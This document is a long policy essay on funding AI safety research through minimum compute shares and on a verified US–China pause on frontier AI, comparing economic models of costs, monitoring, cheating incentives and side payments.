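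The burden is still unequal. Suppose two developers must each move 10 percent of their total compute from customers to safety research. One uses 60 percent of its compute for customers and the other uses 20 percent. If the value of customer services rises with the square root of the compute behind them, as Gan assumes, the first developer's customers lose 9 percent of that value and the second's lose 29 percent. The second developer could take the compute from capability research instead, but would then fall behind its rivals.

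Developers also differ in size, so a quarter of a large developer's compute can support experiments that are too big for a quarter of a small developer's. Several small developers might each use their quarter on the same modest project. The AI Futures Project proposes letting companies meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. Small developers could use this option to pool their contributions.

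### What extra safety compute buys

Gan's model follows one developer through the 18 months and assumes a 75 percent chance that people lose control of AI at full speed. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger of every later model. Its speed, relative to a developer that spends 5 percent of its compute on safety, is

y = ½ + ½ · √(s / 0.05)

where s is the safety share. The first half is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a developer finds out by studying models already in use. Raising s to 14.8 percent nearly triples the safety compute but speeds up learning by only 36 percent. By the end of the 18 months, the hazard is about 43 percent lower than it would have been. The extra knowledge accumulates gradually and protects less at the start, so the probability of catastrophe over the whole period falls from 75 to 58 percent.

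The figure of 14.8 percent comes from capping customers' losses at 11.5 percent of the value of their services over the 18 months. If customers provide all the extra safety compute, their share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, which is a 22 percent reduction in their compute. Under the square-root assumption, this lowers the value of their services by 11.5 percent. Measured over five years, the same loss is less than 0.4 percent, because customers would receive far more compute later. A treaty with such a cap would have to specify the period, or parties could read it as permitting very different losses.

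The developer can reduce the risk further by doing more of the safety research early. All the rules below leave capability research at 50 percent, and customers lose the same 11.5 percent under each of the last three.

| Rule | Safety share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5 percent throughout | 75 percent |
| Constant share | 14.8 percent throughout | 58 percent |
| One change | 25.8 percent for about 12 months, then 5 percent | 52 percent |
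| Several changes | More than a third at first, falling to 5 percent after about 15 months | 51 percent |

Knowledge from early safety research protects every later model, including those in the last three months, when three quarters of the danger occurs. Customers also lose less when a given share of compute goes to safety early, because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models then.

The AI Futures Project's minimum starts low and rises, which is the opposite of the order that Gan's model supports. The two are compatible if the gradual rise happens before the dangerous period begins. The project recommends testing a minimum of 5 to 20 percent in advance, mainly to work out the publication rules. If governments waited until AI could automate software engineering, they would have to start with a high minimum and untested rules.

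### When customers are the cheaper source

In Gan's model, taking chips from capability research slows it down, so customers wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for the chips that the developer will free when it no longer needs capability research. Gan assumes that this happens once AI beats top experts at almost everything. If customers can use the freed chips immediately, their share of compute jumps from 45 to 95 percent, so they lose a lot with each month of delay. In that case, they lose less by giving up some of their compute now so that the developer can finish on time.

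Finishing early is worth much less if the freed chips can't serve customers, for example because the developer built its data centres for training. The table compares one percentage point of safety compute taken from each source, with the point taken from customers set at 1.

| | From customers | From research, if customers can use the freed chips | From research, if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
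| Reduction in hazard | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Customer services lost | 1 | 1.68 | 0.94 |
| Hazard reduction per unit of services lost | 1 | 0.74 | 1.33 |

Research funding reduces the hazard more because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new model. In the middle column, the extra loss to customers outweighs this advantage.

The answer reverses when capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute. One percentage point is then a smaller share of research compute, so losing it delays the finish by less: 0.09 months when research has 65 percent of compute, compared with 0.11 months when it has half. Customers also start with less compute, so each point they give up is worth more to them.

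The most doubtful part of this comparison is probably the assumption that there is a finish. A developer whose AI had just surpassed human experts might keep training stronger models. The danger would then continue, and customers would receive no sudden gain in compute, which would greatly weaken the argument for making them pay.

### Why Anthropic's accounts don't settle it

Gan applies the 64 percent rule to Anthropic's S-1 and concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. At least 73 percent of compute spending did not serve paying customers, but that share includes free users, the company's own use of Claude and existing safety work as well as capability research. Subtracting safety work and the highest estimate for free users leaves about 62 percent, and Gan concedes that capability research could be below 64 percent.

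The shares also change quickly. Gan cites estimates that R&D took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. A treaty that applied the threshold literally might have required OpenAI to protect its customers' access to compute one year and ration it the next.

Gan also makes an argument from how Anthropic uses its compute, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Anthropic has said that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, yet it keeps much of that compute in research. It therefore seems to value the research more than the revenue those chips would earn from customers, partly because it wants to stay ahead of its rivals. A regulator has no reason to protect that advantage and would also count the risk of catastrophe. This is a good reason to look at research first. But customers also benefit from better models, so the argument doesn't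 show that they would lose little from the delay.

The comparison also depends on how quickly extra service loses value. If customers care mostly about having some access and much less about having more, taking compute from them does a lot of harm, so the compute should come from research even if customers could use the freed chips. If the value falls slowly, the compute should come from customers even if they couldn't use those chips. Gan notes that short-run evidence on the demand for AI services points towards the first case, though demand may respond more over longer periods.

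When the required sacrifice is small, whether developers take safety compute only from customers or also from research may hardly affect the chance of catastrophe. At the 11.5 percent cap, allowing cuts to research as well lowers the risk by less than one percentage point compared with the best rule that takes everything from customers. Spending the safety compute early lowers it by almost seven points. Negotiators could set the share and timing of safety compute and let each developer decide which other uses to cut.

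Taking compute only from customers would be a mistake under a much stricter agreement. Each additional chip taken from customers harms them more than the last, and above a cap of about 30 percent, taking chips from research does less harm even if customers could use every freed chip. With a cap of 69 percent, taking compute only from customers leaves a 30 percent risk, while the best rule that also cuts research leaves a 21 percent risk.

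Competition is another reason not to leave the choice to developers. In Gan's racing model, a 25 percent safety share for every lab achieves far less than a common limit on research, because each lab still gains as much as before from moving faster. If labs published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. The AI Futures Project's publication rule covers only the safety compute, so it would not have this effect.

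### An agreed cost and an unknown benefit

Under a minimum share, the cost of safety research is fixed but its benefit is uncertain. Gan shows the extent of this uncertainty by holding a customer-funded safety share at 14.5 percent while varying how productive safety research is.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at full speed | Risk with a 14.5 percent share |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the assumed level | 98 percent | 97 percent |
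| Half | 94 percent | 88 percent |
| As assumed | 75 percent | 58 percent |
| One and a half times | 51 percent | 31 percent |

The same share therefore lowers the risk by about one percentage point or by twenty, and nobody has measured which row is closest to the truth. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares fixed shares with a ceiling on monthly risk. If safety research is less productive than assumed, a fixed share leaves more risk, while a ceiling forces a longer delay. But an auditor can enforce a share by checking how a developer uses its compute, whereas enforcing a ceiling requires measuring the risk itself. In Gan's scenario, a ceiling of about 1 percent a month can be met with a delay of at most one year only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as assumed.

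The assumed productivity of safety research comes from the AI Futures Project, which supposed, "for the sake of example", that full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe and that a system of independent risk assessments could reduce it to around 40 percent. Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve that reduction. If the pause reduced the risk only to 50 percent, the best customer-funded rule would leave a 58 percent risk instead of 51 percent. If full-speed development carried a 25 percent risk, that rule would lower it to 14 percent.

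The model also treats rivals only as a limit on delay and does not convert lost services into money. This is a working paper, and Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft. Gan reports checking all of this output. Separate numerical methods reproduce the main calculations, which can catch algebra mistakes but does not test whether the assumed risks are right.

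Safety work that also advances capability causes a different problem. Gan tests a case in which each unit of safety compute speeds up capability research as much as a fifth of a unit of research compute would, the same rate that the AI Futures Project assumes. With the 14.5 percent share, the risk rises by less than one point, but faster progress brings customers better services, which offsets part of what they gave up. A regulator who knew this could require more safety research within the same cap and lower the risk by another five points. Of the uncertainties Gan tests, this one is most worth resolving before anyone sets a share. Auditors could start by estimating how much each published safety project would improve a developer's products.

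### When compute becomes cheaper

A government can also influence safety spending through the price of compute, for example by taxing chips or subsidising them. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning a prize, and a disaster destroys the prize for everyone. For each developer,

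performance = B · (performance compute)^β

safety = A · (safety compute)^α / performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that the developer causes no disaster. A and B set the overall levels of safety and performance, while α and β measure how strongly each responds to compute. The safety tax, θ, measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with an 80 percent chance of causing no disaster. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to 83 percent. If θ is 1.5, it falls to 77 percent, even though the developer uses twice as much compute for safety. Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β. If θ is lower, a tax on chips would make AI more dangerous unless the government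 spent the revenue on safety.

The same condition matters for a minimum share, because under a fixed share safety compute and performance compute grow together. Gan's main model assumes that learning depends on the share, so 15 percent produces the same progress however many chips the developer owns. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a steep safety tax would make a fixed 15 percent less and less adequate as compute became cheaper. In Canale's experiments, safety effort mostly grew more slowly than model size, which suggests the tax may be mild, but those models were far smaller than frontier systems.

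These results also complicate side payments in the form of cheap chips. If one developer receives a large enough subsidy, its rivals can no longer compete, and it can win the race while being very safe. Rival governments would be unlikely to sign a treaty designed to produce that outcome. Smaller subsidies can increase the danger. When the safety tax is very steep, giving no subsidy is safer than giving either developer a moderate one. Even subsidizing the more cautious developer often reduces safety if that developer is only slightly more cautious than its rival. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by computer for many combinations of assumptions but did not prove them mathematically. The claim about very large subsidies also depends on the prize staying the same size however good the winning system is.

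The subsidies carry this risk because a developer can use cheap chips to improve performance as easily as safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a discount to developers that commit to a level of safety. A treaty could subsidize compute only for safety research that the recipient publishes, which would make the chips much less useful for getting ahead of a rival. The recipient could still move its existing safety work onto the cheap chips and use its own chips for capability research, so the contract would also need to require a minimum amount of safety research at the recipient's own expense.

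## A verified US–China pause

Safety research needs time as well as compute, and the most direct way to gain time is to stop making AI more capable. A country that stops alone may lose its lead, so proposals for a pause usually have the United States and China stop together and inspect each other. The AI Futures Project published a detailed scenario of this kind, *AI 2040 Plan A*, in July 2026 and calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the two governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, from 2030 to 2040. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's writers, argues that the delay itself matters less than the higher safety tax developers could bear during it.

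### What the proposals say about costs

Under Plan A, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario, both governments license the buyers of new AI chips and trace existing chips through sales records. The AI Futures Project thinks this tracing would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Companies then move their chips to licensed sites that the other country's auditors can enter and inspect. In the early 2030s, they train stronger models there under a capability limit that both governments raise at the same rate.

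Plan A compensates some countries directly. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each rival could quickly seize the other's site, so each would destroy its own chips first. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Canada and Mongolia would receive money, jobs and a share of the new AI economy. Other countries that accepted the rules would get data centres, access to the AI models and a share of the wealth.

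The AI Futures Project expects inspection to be cheap. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion. The hardware would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site. Inspectors' salaries and the search for hidden chips would presumably cost extra.

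The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, wants a longer halt. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely. No unmonitored site could hold more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. At 400 trillion operations a second each, those chips would take about 500 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. MIRI concedes that the United States would give up its lead and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. Member countries could get chips to run existing models, but that would not make up for American developers' losses.

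The 2025 review *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a conditional AI safety treaty, which would let companies continue development above a compute threshold as long as they passed audits. A network of AI safety institutes could order a halt if the risk became unacceptable. The parties would therefore pay for audits from the start and might also bear the cost of a halt, which is unknown. None of the three proposals appears to use a shared model like RAINS to divide the costs.

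### What each side gains from a pause

Gan uses an agreement model to examine whether two countries would voluntarily join a pause and then comply with it. One country leads the other by six months. In the main example, survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the most powerful AI is worth another 4, which they split equally if both pause or both race.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Country's own cost | Its payoff |
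|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10 percent | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly while the other pauses | 20 percent | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40 percent | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances secretly | 20 percent | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The first payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A joint pause raises each country's payoff by 1.5 compared with racing, with 0.9 coming from lower risk and 0.6 from lower development costs. But without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, no matter what the other does.

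Monitoring makes cheating less attractive because a country that catches its rival in time can restart its own programme. If monitors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, and the other country has w months to respond, the chance of catching it in time is

1 − e^(−m·w)

A country caught cheating gets the racing payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile when m·w reaches about 0.38, which corresponds to a 32 percent chance of being caught. With 12 months to respond, the monitoring needed lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, less than the 1.5 each gains from the pause.

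This is weak deterrence, since a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The two countries would need six times as much monitoring to reduce that chance to 10 percent. That would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

The time to respond depends on how quickly a secret programme could catch up with the paused leader. A programme that starts when the pause begins would need 12 months. Both countries keep adding chips, so a programme that starts later would catch up faster, even though the leader's visible lead has not changed.

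| Month of the pause | Months needed to catch up | Cost of monitoring | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The payoff from racing is 1.0, so the countries stop gaining from the agreement after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a country that cheats to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. A country that needs two months to restart its programme can sustain cooperation for only 10.9 months.

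These dates all follow from assumed values. Gan notes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and the monitoring cost is also invented. At the start, monitoring costs slightly more than a country's entire development programme (0.86 against 0.8), whereas Kokotajlo expects verification hardware to add at most 1 percent to the price of a data centre. His figure doesn't cover the full cost of finding a secret programme, and the model's figure leaves out the security risk of letting inspectors in. Still, if monitoring is nearly as cheap as he expects, its cost would not end the agreement within the planned 36 months.

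The model may also make cheating too easy, because the follower can use its whole research programme in secret. Under Plan A, it could use only the chips that inspectors had missed. A simplified formula for the time needed to catch up shows how much this matters:

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the capability gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and u is the speed of that learning relative to the follower's own research. A follower that starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up has a u of about 3.9 and a δ of about 13 percent. With only 1.5 percent of its chips, its own research would run at about 12 percent of normal speed, because the model assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, and it would need about 26 months to catch up. Finding most of the chips could therefore more than double the time to respond.

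The model may understate the cost of pausing because it counts the money a country saves on development but not the benefits of better AI that it gives up. If those lost benefits raised the cost from 0.2 to 0.45, the agreement could not start, with all other values unchanged. Negotiators would therefore need a decent estimate of the cost of a joint delay.

The result is just as sensitive to the level of danger. The main example uses milder risks than the racing scenario it is based on, in which racing carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe and a 36-month joint pause lowers it to 2.3 percent. At those higher risks, a country that discovered cheating would at first rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Cooperation would be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The estimated benefit of the pause also depends on the assumption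 that the danger ends once the first country completes its development. If the other country's programme stays dangerous, a 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 7 percent.

### When more danger makes cooperation easier

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh find that greater danger makes cooperation easier. In their model, two firms can either race or "pace", where pacing means advancing no faster than safety research allows. Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. Safety advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. In the simplest case, disaster strikes at a constant rate whenever capability exceeds the safe level, and firms can sustain pacing if that rate is at least (1 − g)(α − β). The table uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½.

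| Rate of disaster | If firms see each other's progress at once | If firms can hide new models for a while |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | They race | They race |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | They may race or pace | They can pace only if the delay is short enough |
| Above 1 | They can pace, and always racing is not an equilibrium | They can pace however long the delay, but may also race |

A firm that can hide its progress for longer gains more by cheating, because it builds a larger lead before its rival responds. When the danger is above the higher threshold, it deters cheating by itself, because a disaster would end the cheat's profits too. In Gan's model, by contrast, deterrence depends on the other country's willingness to restart the race, which extreme danger reduces. A treaty could instead specify a safer response to cheating, such as cutting off the cheat's supply of chips.

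Fudenberg and Koh only suggest that their results might apply to the United States and China. The firms in their model care about profit and pay nothing for development, so a pause saves them no money. But if the model's main finding holds for governments, requiring companies to promptly report new internal models could make a pause easier to sustain.

### Different costs for the leader and the follower

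*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months. A pause would therefore require the United States to give up a chance to finish first and China a chance to catch up.

The main example doesn't show this difference because both countries expect half the control whether they race or pause. If the leader would instead win 60 percent of the control in a race, the gain from a pause, before monitoring costs, would depend on whether the agreement preserves this advantage.

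| Division of control under the pause | Leader's gain | Follower's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 60 to 40 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| Becomes equal | 1.26 | 1.74 |

If the pause preserves the leader's advantage, the follower gains less from complying and is more tempted to cheat, and cooperation lasts only 2.9 months. The follower has more reason to join a pause that makes the two countries equal. Plan A relies partly on this incentive, because China is behind in the scenario and would prefer a tie to losing.

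Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such terms would be unacceptable in Washington. Plan A attracts China by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions American leaders would least like to make. Beijing would see a deal that kept the United States well ahead as containment. In the example, both countries gain under either division, so a bargain is possible in principle. But a leading country that expected to win 80 percent of the control in a race, and put the race's risk of catastrophe at 15 percent, would value the race at 2.77 and an equal pause at 2.5, so it would refuse the pause even if monitoring were free.

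### Shared benefits as a side payment

A side payment could help when the follower gains too little. If the leader keeps its 60 percent, it could pay part of the follower's monitoring bill. Together they could spend up to their combined gain of 3.0 on monitoring, which would extend cooperation from 2.9 months to about six. The agreement would still be short because the payment funds more monitoring but doesn't make cheating less tempting.

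A benefit that both countries lose if either cheats is better at prolonging cooperation. With equal stakes, a benefit worth only 0.1 to each would extend cooperation from 18.9 months to almost 26. If they received it whether or not they cheated, it would not extend cooperation at all, because the value of cheating would also rise by 0.1. Requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader would have a similar effect, extending cooperation to 25.5 months, and would also make the pause safer.

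Shared AI benefits are therefore most useful when the provider can withdraw them. A country can cut off access to models running in its own data centres, but it can't take back an algorithm it has shared. Plan A would require frontier companies to publish their algorithms while keeping the trained models' weights private. Published algorithms would help inspectors and give China a reason to join, but a secret programme could use them too.

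How much a government values a promised share of future wealth depends on how much wealth it expects. In Plan A, the yearly dividend for each American rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. A government that expected growth like this might make large sacrifices for even a small share, while one that did not would probably ask for money or data centres immediately.

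It is less clear how much the two powers need to offer other countries. Astral Codex Ten calls their inclusion "a nice gesture", since none of them could do much with AI on their own. Finke assumes that some countries outside an agreement could still develop frontier AI and notes that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. If Finke is right, paying such countries to join would serve the two powers' own interests, much as donors to the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund had their own reasons to pay.

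### How a pause would end

The cost of a pause also depends on its length, which the parties may not know when they sign. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear arms, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that sets out conditions under which it would end entirely. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely resume. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fixed period would give negotiators a minimum length from which to estimate costs, but not a maximum.

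Plan A sets a date partly because it does not expect the deal to last. The START treaties on nuclear arms eventually lapsed, and the AI Futures Project estimates that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent of chips could gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also make secret training easier over time.

Data centre construction continues under Plan A, and Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers this dangerous. If the deal collapsed, developers could use the extra compute to advance much faster than before. The same process shortens the time to respond in Gan's model, where cooperation lasts 18.9 months if compute doubles every six months, but 10.9 months if it doubles every three. Plan A depends on owners destroying their chips before anyone can use them in a new race.

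One person who worked on the scenario, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, suggests restricting the supply of chips instead and letting algorithms improve, which might gain 15 to 30 years. Slower growth in compute would give each side longer to respond to cheating. But customers would have less compute than under Plan A, where they could use the new chips during the pause, so this kind of agreement could cost more each year.

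### Where the talks stand

The two governments have so far agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to pause it. Shortly before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) argued that they should discuss AI even though earlier dialogues had failed. Its reasons were that Chinese models would probably soon match American ones at finding security flaws, and that criminals could misuse either country's models anywhere. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw "little sign of an AI arms control agreement" between the two countries.

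On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, but its outcome is unclear. As of December, neither government appears to have agreed to count chips, admit inspectors or share the costs of a pause.

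Kokotajlo now favours introducing American rules first and then inviting China to join, according to Rodriguez and Cox. This would avoid waiting for a treaty, but the choice of rule matters while China continues to race. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race at full speed. If the United States alone devoted 25 percent of its compute to safety research and 5 percent to capability research, the risk would fall to 41 percent. An American limit on monthly risk would instead raise the overall risk to 97 percent, because it would slow the United States late in the race and let China nearly catch up when both countries' models were most dangerous.

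Even the better rule could make a later agreement harder. As the American lead narrowed, the time China needed to catch up with a paused leader would fall as low as 4.5 months, below the minimum of 6.9 months that an agreement requires in the main example. If the United States waited until then to invite China, an agreement would require cheaper monitoring or a larger gain from cooperation.

### The case against a pause

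Some critics reject Plan A because they doubt the danger. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Someone can still prefer racing while believing there is some risk, as the leader with a 15 percent estimate shows. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, but agrees that anyone who disagrees with that should oppose the plan.

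Other critics accept the danger but think neither government would agree. Mowshowitz lists this among the main criticisms. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* calls the scenario half a deal, because it explains how each country would monitor the other but not how they would make joint decisions. Each government would also have to let its greatest rival gain the power to cripple its economy. One of the scenario's authors replied that even a deal without detailed procedures would be much better than the present situation. That may be true, but a government deciding whether to sign would want to know who could order a halt and what the country would lose.

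The AI Futures Project also expects strong opposition from leading AI companies, which would lose the chance to gain more power. The scenario includes little about how supporters would overcome this opposition because its premise is that the American government makes good decisions.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that major political change happens only in a crisis and that Plan A should be ready when one comes. However, the technology for verifying what happens inside data centres would take an estimated one to two years to prepare, and the takeoff in Gan's scenario lasts only 18 months at full speed. If governments waited for a crisis at the start of the takeoff before developing the technology, it might not be ready until most of the danger had passed or a catastrophe had happened. They could develop it now for less than $10 billion, without first agreeing to a pause.
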